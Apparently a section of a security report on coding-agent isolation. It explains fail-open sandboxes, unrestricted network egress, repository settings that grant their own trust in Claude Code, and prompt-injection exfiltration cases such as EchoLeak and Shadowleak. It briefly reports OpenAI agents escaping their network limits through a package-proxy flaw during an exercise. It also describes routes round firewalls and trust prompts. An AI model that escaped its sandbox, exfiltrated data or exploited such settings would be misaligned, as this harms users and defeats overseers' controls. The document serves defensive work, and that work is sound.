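Both failures violate a principle much older than agents, that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this principle, which they called "fail-safe defaults", in their list of design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credited the idea to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965.

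Their main argument was that a design mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and people soon complain. A mistake in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. CVE-2025-66479 allowed access it should have blocked even though the user had written an allowlist, because the code treated an empty allowlist as permission for everything.

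Other parts of Claude Code's sandbox follow the principle. On Linux, a program that ignores the proxy has no network access, even to permitted hosts. When an address in the list of blocked domains is ambiguous, Claude Code blocks every interpretation it can identify, but it never interprets an ambiguous allowlist entry more broadly than the user wrote it.

The sandbox feature that replaces credentials with placeholders can fail closed or open. If the proxy isn't set up to put the real value back into outgoing requests, logins fail and nothing leaks. But if the pattern meant to find the secret in a file matches nothing, sandboxed commands on Linux can read the real file by default. Anthropic's reason is that the file may not contain the credential, and it advises users to block the file entirely if the pattern might miss.

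Anthropic has also added optional fail-closed settings elsewhere. Since April 2026, an administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start until it has fetched the organisation's current settings. Since November, programmers who build agents with Anthropic's software kit can make an action stop when the check they wrote for it fails. Like `failIfUnavailable`, these settings protect only organisations that turn them on.

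### The choice on 400 machines

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy to use, so that people would apply it routinely and correctly. They called this "psychological acceptability", and it is a good reason to hesitate before making every sandbox fail closed.

Refusing to start without isolation can make a tool unusable. Anthropic learned this with Cowork, its agent for general office work, which first ran entirely inside a virtual machine and couldn't be used if the virtual machine failed to start. The problem is worse across a mixed set of machines, because Claude Code with `failIfUnavailable` on exits at startup on every native Windows computer. If the sandbox stops developers from working, they may turn it off or switch to an agent without one, and then they lose its protection even when it would have worked. Working without the sandbox is also less convenient, since Anthropic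 reported that permission prompts fell by 84% when it used the sandbox internally.

The fallback still leaves some protection, because Claude Code automatically waives approval prompts only for sandboxed commands. A developer without the sandbox should therefore see more prompts, but given the approval habits Anthropic measured, prompts are a poor substitute for it.

The main argument against failing open is that people take more risks when they think they are protected. A developer who believes the sandbox is on may let the agent work unattended or use it on an unfamiliar repository, while one who knows it is off can take other precautions. Anthropic encouraged confidence in the sandbox at launch by writing that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but its current documentation calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary".

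An invented example shows how the costs compare. A company turns on the sandbox for 400 Linux machines, and 5% of them lack bubblewrap:

| | Sandbox fails open | Sandbox fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines where Claude Code runs | 400 | 380 |
| Machines with commands unconfined | 20 | 0 |
| Support requests | Probably none | 20 |
| When the company finds the problem | When someone checks | At the next start |

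If each support request takes half an hour, failing closed creates a one-time total of ten hours of work for the company. Failing open leaves the 20 unconfined machines exposed until someone notices. A warning on the developer's screen may shorten that time, but the developer might ignore it, the administrator doesn't see it, and nobody may be watching an automated build server. Spot checks are unreliable too. If the administrator tests ten of the 400 machines at random, the chance of missing all 20 faulty ones is about 60%.

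With these numbers, failing closed is clearly better. But if 150 of the machines ran native Windows, failing closed would lock out more than a third of the developers on the first morning, and some managers would demand that the company withdraw the policy. In that case, the company should find and fix the unsupported machines before turning on `failIfUnavailable`. It should still turn the setting on immediately for machines that handle customer data or code from strangers.

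Cowork's redesign suggests a way to avoid much of this trade-off. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside it. Agent-written code still runs under the virtual machine's limits, and if the virtual machine fails, Cowork can respond to the user and help find the fault. If its sandbox fails, a coding agent could similarly keep answering questions and reading files but refuse to run commands.

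### Defaults in other coding agents

Coding agents differ in whether the sandbox is on to begin with. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a paper from the security company NCC Group, compared Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex as they stood in May 2026:

| Product | What Plaskett found |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, command line | No sandbox by default; the agent relies on permission rules |
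| Claude Cowork | Runs in a virtual machine |
| Cursor editor on macOS | Seatbelt sandbox on by default |
| Cursor, command line | Three sandbox modes with different network limits, and one mode with no sandbox |
| Codex, command line | Sandbox settings separate from approval settings; code for macOS, Linux and Windows |

Cursor's sandbox is on by default, so unlike Claude Code's, it protects people who never open the settings. Because of the sandbox, Cursor lets the agent write and run programs inside the project without asking, and prompts the user only when the agent tries to reach outside the project or the trusted network addresses. If the sandbox is missing, a Cursor user is therefore less protected than a Claude Code user who never turned one on, because the Claude Code user still gets prompts.

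Every agent Plaskett reviewed can run tools outside the sandbox, usually with the user's permission. He considers this boundary a promising target for further security research. The three vendors use similar designs, so a flaw in one agent often turns up in another. An administrator who reads an advisory about a rival product should therefore test their own for the same fault.

When its sandbox is unavailable, Cursor notifies the user and falls back to checking commands against an allowlist, according to the title of a thread on its user forum, *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. This is better than running everything unconfined, but an allowlist is a much weaker barrier than a sandbox, as an earlier flaw in Cursor showed.

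One user in the thread, on a recent Mac, saw the warning every time they started the command-line version from February 2026, although the sandbox seemed to work in the editor. Seatbelt is part of macOS, so a missing package probably wasn't the cause. Users soon ignore a warning that appears at every start, especially when they can't do anything about it.

### Confirming that isolation is active

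An administrator should first require the sandbox centrally. Anthropic recommends three managed settings. One turns the sandbox on, `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code if the sandbox can't start, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false, prevents the model from retrying a blocked command outside it. Developers can't override these values in their own settings, but they can still exclude particular commands from the sandbox there, so the administrator should review those exclusions too. If some machines run native Windows, the administrator can deliver the configuration only to macOS and Linux machines, or move the Windows users to WSL2 or a container.

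CVE-2025-66479 showed that the sandbox's behavior can differ from what the administrator intended when configuring it. The only way to check is to attempt something harmless that the sandbox should block. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run the test commands and warns against typing them at Claude Code's shell prompt, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox, the tester should decline.

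One test is to have Claude create an empty file in the home folder, which should fail unless the policy allows writing there. Another is to have Claude run a command that contacts a harmless website not on the list of permitted domains, which should also fail. The tester should also try both from an ordinary terminal, where they should succeed, because a connection failure could otherwise be mistaken for a working network sandbox. A company that had set an empty allowlist in November 2025 could have found the flaw in a minute with the network test.

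Logs of blocked actions can't replace these tests, because a machine without a sandbox records no sandbox blocks and so appears to have unusually few violations. What gets logged can also change. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic added a telemetry event that covered tool calls blocked by the sandbox, and on 27 October it stopped sending the event.

The tests are short enough to automate. An administrator can run them on every machine after each update to Claude Code, the operating system or the policy, and collect the results centrally. A build server can run them at the start of each job, under the same account and settings as the agent, and should stop the job if the file appears in the home folder or the website responds.

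## Unbounded egress: an agent platform with no outbound limits

The second product Eykholt and colleagues tested in 2025 was a platform where customers built their own agents. Code running on the platform could contact any server on the internet.

The platform was a new feature of a larger AI service that already gave customers a playground for chatting with models. It added a library of ready-made tools so that customers could build a chatbot agent, test it and publish it at a randomly generated public address.

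Two of the tools ran Python code on the provider's servers. One was an interpreter that ran code the model wrote. The other let customers build new tools by describing each tool's inputs and supplying its code. The developers restricted these tools very little. They saw the platform as a place for experiments and assumed that customers would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. But customers can only add safeguards to their own agents, because the containers the agents run in and the network around them belong to the provider.

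The testers considered one attacker, a customer with an ordinary account. Any customer can build a malicious agent, so the testers looked instead for ways to reach parts of the provider's systems that no agent should reach. When they prompted the model for code that would open a remote command session, it flagged the code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The tool builder's debugging page ran the customer's code directly, without involving the model.

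The platform exists to run customers' code, so a command filter like the one in IBM's GitHub test would make little sense. The platform's security therefore depended on the container.

### How the flaws made each other worse

The container had no limits on outgoing traffic and few limits on which system functions a program could call. It also held things an agent didn't need, including root certificates, the addresses of internal services and details about the provider's systems. Its storage remained after the container was gone, so data from one session could appear in another.

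Some of these faults are more serious in a container with an open network. An intruder there can use internal addresses, which are worth little without a connection, to decide where to look next. Root certificates usually contain no secrets, but programs use them to determine which servers to trust, so they may help the intruder's programs connect to what they find. Eykholt and colleagues warn that these leftovers could help an attacker gain more privileges or move to other systems.

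Because of the storage fault, an intruder might find another customer's files in the container, whereas a clean container would have held only the intruder's own. The open network let them search through a remote session and copy out whatever they found.

Outbound limits would have cut off the remote session, but they would not have stopped the attacker from reading another customer's leftover files. The attacker was also a customer, so their code could have printed those files to the debugging page, where they could read them without any forbidden connection. The provider also had to clean up the storage.

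By contrast, an outsider who plants instructions in something that a published agent reads may never see the agent's replies, and so needs another way to collect the data.

### Why egress decides the size of a loss

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term *prompt injection*, described this situation in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally.

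It is hard to give up an agent's access to private data or its exposure to text from strangers. People usually connect an agent to private data because they want it to use that data, and an email inbox contains both. Outgoing traffic is easier to control because it passes through ordinary software with predictable rules. Suppose injected code reads 50,000 customer records. If it can contact any server, it may upload them all within seconds. If it can't send them anywhere, the company still has an incident to investigate, but the records have not leaked.

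Willison listed 14 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025. He wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he knew of, usually by closing the route the data took. This is sensible, since a vendor can change a rule about links much more reliably than it can change how a model responds to text. But the model still has access to private data and still reads untrusted content, so the next route someone discovers is just as dangerous.

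A vendor can also close routes only in its own product. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and someone who connects an email tool to a web tool may complete the trifecta even if neither vendor made a mistake. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three parts by itself, because it could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests.

Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect, say, 95% of injection attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each email has an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will.

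The trifecta describes only data theft, but an agent with no network connection can still delete files or corrupt code. A related guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", covers some of that harm. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, explains that an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. He concedes that the agents people want often do all three.

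Egress limits also matter when no outsider is involved, because they can protect other companies' systems from a developer's own agents. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity exercise. The agents were supposed to have no general internet access, but they got out through a flaw in a package proxy.

### Limits that check a name

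Many providers limit outgoing traffic, but some limits depend on information that the restricted program supplies. Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code, is a well-documented example. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a new sandbox can reach the whole public internet by default. The user can instead block everything or permit only certain domains and address ranges. An empty list of permitted destinations blocks all traffic, unlike an empty list in CVE-2025-66479.

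Most web traffic is encrypted, so a firewall can't normally read the requests inside it. Vercel's firewall instead reads the hostname that a program sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, and compares it with the user's list. But the program in the sandbox chooses that hostname, and Vercel warns that the encrypted request can ask for a different site. If the same servers host both sites, the request may reach one that the user never permitted. Many hosting companies reject such a mismatch, but the firewall does not by default.

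*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel's network filtering that could let an agent pass data to an unapproved server through an approved one. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told his team that it needed time to find a patch and did not yet know how it would fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

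The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so, in Hoffman's words, "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine". Someone who runs untrusted code on private data in Vercel Sandbox can block all traffic instead of relying on the name check, if the job can run without network access.

For a stronger check, the firewall must decrypt the connection, inspect the request and encrypt it again. Vercel's firewall does this only for domains where the user has set rules about individual requests. It can then force each request to name the permitted site. For other domains, Vercel recommends permitting specific hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

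The rules are easy to misread. A rule for certain requests affects only those requests, and the firewall allows the rest unless a final rule rejects them. Permitting a range of IP addresses opens the whole range, regardless of the domain rules. A policy that lists only address ranges also leaves DNS unrestricted, so a program can send data out through the lookups that turn hostnames into addresses.

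Tuttle (2026) made the general point on Vercel's own blog two months before AIR's report, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. He wrote that untrusted code needs only "one network path that the security model failed to account for", such as open DNS or a trusted package service that becomes a relay.

### EchoLeak and the permitted service

Even a firewall that identified every destination correctly would let traffic through to permitted services, and some of those services can forward it elsewhere. This happened in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's emails and files.

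*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public information. An outsider sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked a question that made Copilot retrieve the email, Copilot followed the instructions and put private details into its answer in a form that made the recipient's software contact an outside server. The recipient did not have to click anything. Microsoft had restricted which sites an answer could load content from, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside content on request, and the data was sent out through this service.

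The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Turning these on makes Copilot safer but less useful to people whose work depends on outside email.

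*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 ("Critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 ("High"). Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* labels it CWE-74, a broad category for injection. Both labels describe how the attacker got in, so someone searching vulnerability records for failures of egress control would probably miss the case.

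Reddy and Gujral also judged which defences should stop the final step, in which data leaves without a click:

| Defence | Expected to stop the leak? |
|---|---|
| Marking outside text as untrusted in the prompt | No |
| Using only internal sources by default | No |
| Restricting the format of answers | No |
| Allowlist for web addresses | Yes |
| Strict limits on what an answer can load | Yes |
| Image proxy that accepts only signed addresses | Yes |
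| Human approval for external content | Yes |
| Monitoring outgoing data | No |

They ran no experiments, so these are predictions, and some are doubtful. The "No" for internal sources is too harsh, because they write elsewhere that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The "Yes" for human approval is too generous, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Microsoft already limited what an answer could load, but the limit would have worked only if nobody could reach an arbitrary address through any permitted service, which is hard to verify for a company that runs as many services as Microsoft.

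A customer may be unable to see such a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The research agent's servers sent the data, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on a company's computers. The attack worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests.

### Denying by default, from outside the sandbox

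Cloudflare (2026) offers its customers the kind of allowlist that Eykholt and colleagues recommend for outgoing traffic. Once a developer lists the permitted hosts, the sandbox can reach only those.

How hard it is to restrict an agent to a list of approved destinations depends on its job. An agent that fixes code may need only a repository, a package registry and a model provider, but one that researches a market needs websites that nobody can list in advance. McKerchar notes that every new integration also requires a change to the list, which becomes a burden across many agents.

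Tuttle suggests changing the outbound limits during a job. The sandbox can reach the package registry while trusted setup code installs libraries, then loses that access before the agent's own code runs. This closes one outbound route when the risk is highest, but an agent that discovers a missing library halfway through will have to stop or ask for help.

An attacker can still use the destinations a firewall permits, and some are much riskier than others. A server that only hands out files gives an attacker few options. A storage or code-hosting service may accept uploads to any account, including the attacker's, so permitting a single storage folder is much safer than permitting the whole service. If the folder shares a hostname with the rest of the service, the firewall must read the requests to tell them apart.

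The program that enforces the list should run where the agent can't change it. Vercel's firewall runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox's virtual machine, and redirects outgoing connections through itself, so even code with full control inside the virtual machine can't switch it off. Customers can also send selected requests through their own proxy, which can remove sensitive fields, keep records or refuse an operation.

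A proxy that reads encrypted traffic needs the sandbox to trust its certificate, and some programs will not accept it. McKerchar warns that network controls can fail in ways that are hard to debug. The proxy can also have flaws of its own, as OpenAI's package proxy did, so its operator should patch and test it as carefully as any server exposed to attackers. The hardening plan in OpenAI's technical report on the breach starts with network and access protections across its research systems.

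### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An attacker who steals a password or API key (a secret string that identifies a program to a service) can keep using it from elsewhere after the sandbox no longer exists. Vercel and Cloudflare let developers keep keys outside the sandbox, where a proxy adds them to requests to the intended service.

However, code in the sandbox can still use a key's authority. If the key permits deleting a database, an injected instruction may be able to delete it through the proxy. Each key should therefore allow only what the task needs, which means more keys to issue and manage.

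The proxy must also send the key to the right place. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reported in December that a flaw in Docker Sandboxes could let a malicious update to a third-party agent kit redirect keys to an attacker's server, even though the user had approved the kit earlier. Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in version 0.55.0, according to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. Anyone who used third-party kits with an older version should update and consider replacing their keys.

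To address this kind of risk, McKerchar proposes that the agent only choose a fixed operation, such as listing firewall rules, while a separate process holds the key, builds the network request and returns the result. The design resembles GitHub's structured requests and sacrifices the same flexibility. McKerchar recommends starting with the three to five most sensitive integrations. He found no single project that provided the complete design.

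### Short-lived environments

If the provider of IBM's platform had destroyed each container and its storage after a session, one customer could not have found another's files there. An intruder would also have lost any foothold in the container when the session ended.

Destroying containers would not have removed the certificates if they were part of the image, the template from which the platform creates each container, because every new container would have included them. The provider would have had to clean the image, and Eykholt and colleagues recommend making that part of the build process.

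A short lifetime does not stop data from leaving during the session, and sending it out may take only seconds. It also does not help if the agent keeps a memory elsewhere. McKerchar distinguishes an injected instruction that lasts for one session from one that the agent saves to its memory, which takes effect again each time the memory loads. An agent can also pass instructions to other agents through its output or a shared database. McKerchar advises security teams to log every write to memory as a security event.

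Users wait longer with fresh environments because the agent must download its libraries again and may lose unfinished work. Deleting the container can also destroy evidence investigators need, so the logs have to be copied out first.

### Inspecting what leaves

Data-loss controls examine the traffic that the other limits let through. They can look for personal details, long random-looking strings or text in a known key format, and flag unusually large uploads and traffic to newly registered domains. Many companies already have such tools for their employees' traffic. A company can also plant a *canary token*, a fake secret that no legitimate program uses, and raise an alarm if it appears in outgoing traffic.

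These controls detect only what they are configured to detect. A program can rewrite data so that it no longer matches a pattern, or send it in amounts below an upload limit. The controls can also inspect the contents of encrypted traffic only if it is decrypted, which brings back the difficulties of a proxy that reads encrypted connections.

Stricter rules produce more false alarms. If a company's agents make 200,000 requests a day and the rules wrongly flag one in a thousand, someone has to deal with 200 false alerts a day. Blocking the flagged requests automatically would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. McKerchar suggests logging without blocking at first, to learn what normal agent traffic looks like, and then adding alerts for large uploads and unfamiliar domains.

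When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, as in EchoLeak and Shadowleak, the company using it may have no traffic to inspect. The company has to rely on the vendor's egress controls, and its own most dependable control is choosing which mailboxes, files and other data to connect to the agent.

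## Self-granting trust: a repository that switches off the trust prompt

Command filters, sandboxes and network limits all depend on settings, and a coding agent takes some settings from the project folder it is about to work in. In Claude Code versions before 2.1.53, a repository's settings file could stop the program from asking whether the user trusted that repository.

### Why projects carry settings

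A team of twelve might want its agents to format code after every edit, connect to the team's bug tracker and never read the folder of production keys. If the settings file is in the repository, one person writes it and everyone else receives it with the code. Without a shared file, each person has to set this up separately, and someone who forgets the rule about keys may never notice.

The drawback is that anyone who can commit to the repository can change the file. In *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out that developers see such files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code. Yet some settings in these files start programs. A hook, for example, can run a command as soon as a session starts. A project can also define MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running commands that the project supplies.

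Code editors had this problem before agents did. Microsoft's VS Code added a trust prompt in June 2021 after repeated leaks through project settings, as Crosley recounts in *Repo Shouldn't Vote on Its Own Trust*. Theia IDE largely follows VS Code's model and opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode. The user can read the files, but features that could run code stay off until they trust the folder.

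Claude Code shows its own trust prompt when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted. The prompt is useful only if Claude Code applies nothing dangerous from the folder beforehand.

### How CVE-2026-33068 removed the prompt

Claude Code has several *permission modes*, which determine when it asks for approval. One of them skips permission prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments such as containers. A settings file can set which mode new sessions start in.

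According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 determined the permission mode from the settings files, including the repository's, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. If the repository's file selected the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt too.

This shortcut would make some sense if the user had chosen that mode, since they presumably wouldn't want to be asked questions. The mistake was to give the repository's choice the same effect as the user's.

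A developer might download an unfamiliar library and ask Claude Code to explain it. She sees no trust prompt, but this may not seem odd to her because Claude Code remembers the folders she has trusted. The session is already in the permissive mode, so if a planted instruction in the library's documentation leads the agent to run a command, she gets no approval prompt either. The setting does not run anything by itself, so OSV describes the flaw as making it easier for an attacker's repository to get tools to run.

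OSV lists a score of 7.7 out of 10 ("High") and the label CWE-807, the closest CWE match for self-granting trust. The score is for an attack that requires no account on the victim's machine but does require the victim to open the repository. *CVE-2026-33068* from CERT.hr, Croatia's national incident response team, gives a score of 8.8, probably under an older version of the scoring system. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) dates the advisory to 19 March 2026. The CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), appeared the next day. In that record, CISA reports no exploitation but rates the technical impact as total.

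According to Crosley, the fix in version 2.1.53 makes Claude Code first decide whether to show the trust prompt and then work out the permission mode. After the user trusted a repository, it could still request the permissive mode. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a report of 7 May 2026, found that such a request triggered a second warning, in red, with refusal as the default answer. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.257 the request has had no effect when it comes from a project's settings.

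### The same mistake with servers and network requests

Check Point had already reported two flaws with the same order of operations. In one, CVE-2025-59536, a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, and Claude Code ran their startup commands before the user could read the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September 2025, 19 days after the report, by requiring the user's approval before the servers could start. It published the CVE on 3 October.

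In CVE-2026-21852, a project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests, so the user's API key could reach an attacker's server before the user had answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed this on 28 December 2025, two months after the report, by holding back all requests until the user accepts. It published the CVE on 21 January 2026.

ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists scores of 8.7 for the first flaw and 5.3 for the second. The lower score may understate the risk to a company whose developers share a workspace on Anthropic's platform. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a single key stolen through the second flaw gave them access to files other people had uploaded to the workspace, whereas running code through the first flaw compromised one developer's machine.

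Anthropic fixed these problems one at a time, as researchers reported them. Adversa AI criticises the company for never reviewing the convention that a project's files can change how the agent treats the project. The criticism is reasonable, because the October advisory described the general problem five months before CVE-2026-33068 became public. A review would have had to cover the finite list of things Claude Code does at startup.

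Checking trust first did not prevent a later flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes how Claude Code made that check but relied on a file in the repository to determine which folder it was in. An attacker could make a malicious repository appear connected to a folder the user already trusted, and its hooks then ran without a prompt. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's path, which makes the attack harder, though many people keep their projects in predictable places.

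### TrustFall and informed consent

By May 2026, Claude Code waited for the user to answer the trust prompt before starting a project's MCP servers. Adversa AI objected that users could not tell what their answer permitted. It tested four command-line agents and found that all four started a project's servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, because files in the project could approve the servers. All four also preselected the answer that grants trust, so the user only had to press Enter.

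| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers? | Prompt lists them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No |

These servers have the user's full rights and, in Claude Code, run outside the sandbox. They can read login keys and the code of other projects, and they start running before the model makes any tool call.

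Claude Code's prompt read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It said Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder, but did not mention the servers or anything outside the folder. Adversa AI argues that a reasonable person thinks the question is about the code in the folder and does not realise that it also covers programs with access to the whole machine. An older prompt, which Anthropic replaced in version 2.1, warned that project servers could run code and gave the user the option of trusting the folder with the servers turned off.

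Adversa AI also finds Anthropic's warnings inconsistent. A project that requested the permissive mode triggered the red warning, but one that approved its own servers triggered no extra warning. The servers can do harm without any action by the model, while the permissive mode leads to harm only if the model does something harmful.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, according to Adversa AI. Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary, and holds that anyone who accepts it consents to all of the project's configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because programs started before the user answered the prompt. If they start afterwards, the boundary is working as designed. Anthropic said the red warning was an extra layer of defence for a different part of the product.

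Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw its boundary there and questions only whether users understand it. It tested the other three agents after receiving Anthropic's reply. It saw the result as a convention the vendors share rather than a flaw to report to each of them, and it includes no replies from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

Anthropic's position suits developers who open a project to run it. Someone who asks an agent to fix a failing test will soon run the project's test suite, and an unconfined hostile test suite can do as much damage as a hostile server. A separate question about servers would therefore give them little extra protection. A single boundary is also easier to explain and test than a different rule for each setting.

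But people also use agents to examine code before deciding whether to run it. If one prompt covers both reading the code and starting its servers, they have to make that decision before the agent has examined the code. The comparison with a test suite also fails for anyone who uses the sandbox, because it would confine the tests but not the servers.

Adversa AI has the better argument about consent, because Anthropic has treated an unclear prompt as a security problem before. In July 2025, Check Point reported that a project's hooks ran without further approval after the user accepted a prompt about executing files "with your permission". The user had already agreed when the hooks ran, as in Adversa AI's test of the servers, but Anthropic still published an advisory and made the warning more explicit. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this change would make it much harder to get users to consent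 to a malicious project.

A better prompt might not protect many people. Few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command, and a list of server names is harder to judge than a command because an attacker can name a server after any common tool. Adversa AI's other proposal, which doesn't depend on users reading carefully, is for agents to ignore server approvals in project files. Developers who want a team's servers would then have to opt in through their own settings.

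### What Claude Code does now

Anthropic has since changed some of this. In May the trust prompt listed nothing. By October 2026, according to Anthropic, it listed the actions a project's settings would allow without approval and the extra folders they would open. When a user moves a running session to an untrusted folder, the prompt also lists the hooks and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate.

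A project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt in interactive sessions. Anthropic now writes that "a cloned repository can't approve its own servers", but it says this about folders the user hasn't trusted. An administrator should therefore assume that a project can still approve its own servers once the user has trusted the folder, which is the situation Adversa AI described.

In automated runs, such as those on a build server, no one is there to answer a trust prompt, and Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without showing one. In Adversa AI's demonstration on its own test project, an MCP server defined by the project sent out the build job's secrets within seconds of the start. On a real project, a stranger's pull request could add such a server. Anthropic's documentation describes ways to start Claude Code without the project's settings and servers, but the operator has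 to choose one.

Gemini CLI handles this case more safely. If its folder-trust feature is on and nobody has trusted the folder, an automated run stops with an error, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. The operator can bypass the check, but only deliberately. In interactive use, a person who declines to trust a folder can continue in a restricted mode that connects to no MCP servers and loads no custom commands. This mode suits someone who only wants to read the code.

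Adversa AI advises companies to run Claude Code automatically only on code that someone has reviewed, and to keep production credentials off any machine that processes outside pull requests. If a machine has run Claude Code on strangers' repositories without these precautions, the company should replace the credentials that the machine could reach. Clean logs are weak evidence of safety, because a malicious server can finish its attack before the session begins.

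### Which settings take precedence

According to Anthropic, when an option is set in more than one place, Claude Code gives priority to an organisation's managed settings, then to command-line options, the user's personal settings for that project, the project's shared settings, and finally the user's general settings. A repository's shared settings therefore override the preferences a user has set for all projects.

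That order is convenient for ordinary preferences. If a team has agreed on a particular model, its choice should replace each member's usual one. For security it is the wrong way round, because a stranger's project would override the user's own precautions. Claude Code therefore makes exceptions for many security settings:

| What a project's shared settings try to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Block an action or require approval for it | Takes effect immediately |
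| Let an action run without approval | Takes effect after the user trusts the folder, unless a rule elsewhere blocks the action or requires approval |
| Select the mode that skips permission prompts | No effect |
| Stop the agent's file tools from reading outside the project | Takes effect |
| Lift the user's own block on such reads | No effect |
| Turn hooks back on after the user has turned them off in general settings | Takes effect |

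Anthropic's *Settings reference* states the principle behind the two rows on file reads: a repository can turn the block on for itself "but can't lift yours". The hooks setting doesn't follow this principle. A user who has turned hooks off for every project may believe that no project can run them, but a repository can turn them back on. To prevent this, the user has to turn hooks off on the command line each time, or an administrator has to turn them off centrally.

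Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that central settings override all others, except that for a few security options a stricter lower-level value still applies. Central settings are therefore the natural place to deal with TrustFall, and Adversa AI recommends that administrators use them to turn off automatic approval of project servers and list the servers developers may use. A developer working alone can put the same settings file on their own machine.

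### Trust first, then only restrictions

These cases suggest that an agent should decide whether to trust a project before it acts on anything the project's authors wrote, and that project settings should be able to narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them.

An agent can read some project files before the user trusts the folder. Gemini CLI scans a folder for commands, servers, hooks and skills before it asks about trust, and Google says it displays them to help the user make an informed decision. Reading a file to display it is much safer than applying it. But the decision to trust the folder should depend only on the user's answer and on records kept outside the project. This restriction would have prevented CVE-2026-40068.

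Claude Code keeps a user's personal settings for a project in a file inside the project folder, so a malicious repository could include a file with the same name. Claude Code uses the version-control program git to check whether the file belongs to the repository. But running git in an unfamiliar folder can execute hooks from that folder, so Claude Code generally waits until the user has trusted the folder before running the check or applying the file's permissions. Before version 2.1.207, according to Anthropic, it could apply server approvals from such a file in a folder the user had never trusted.

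Under the second part, a project can only remove permissions. Suppose a user lets the agent run tests and push code without asking. If the project forbids pushing, the agent may only run tests. If the project approves deployments, the agent still has to ask before it deploys. A mistake or an attack in the project's file can therefore make the agent less useful but can't give it more permissions.

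Claude Code doesn't go this far. It applies a project's permissions once the user accepts the trust prompt. Under a strict version, teams couldn't share approvals through the repository, so thirty developers would each have to approve the same test command. They would see more prompts and probably read them less carefully. An organisation can avoid most of this by putting common approvals in its managed settings. An open-source project has no administrator to do that for its contributors, so each would have to approve the commands separately.

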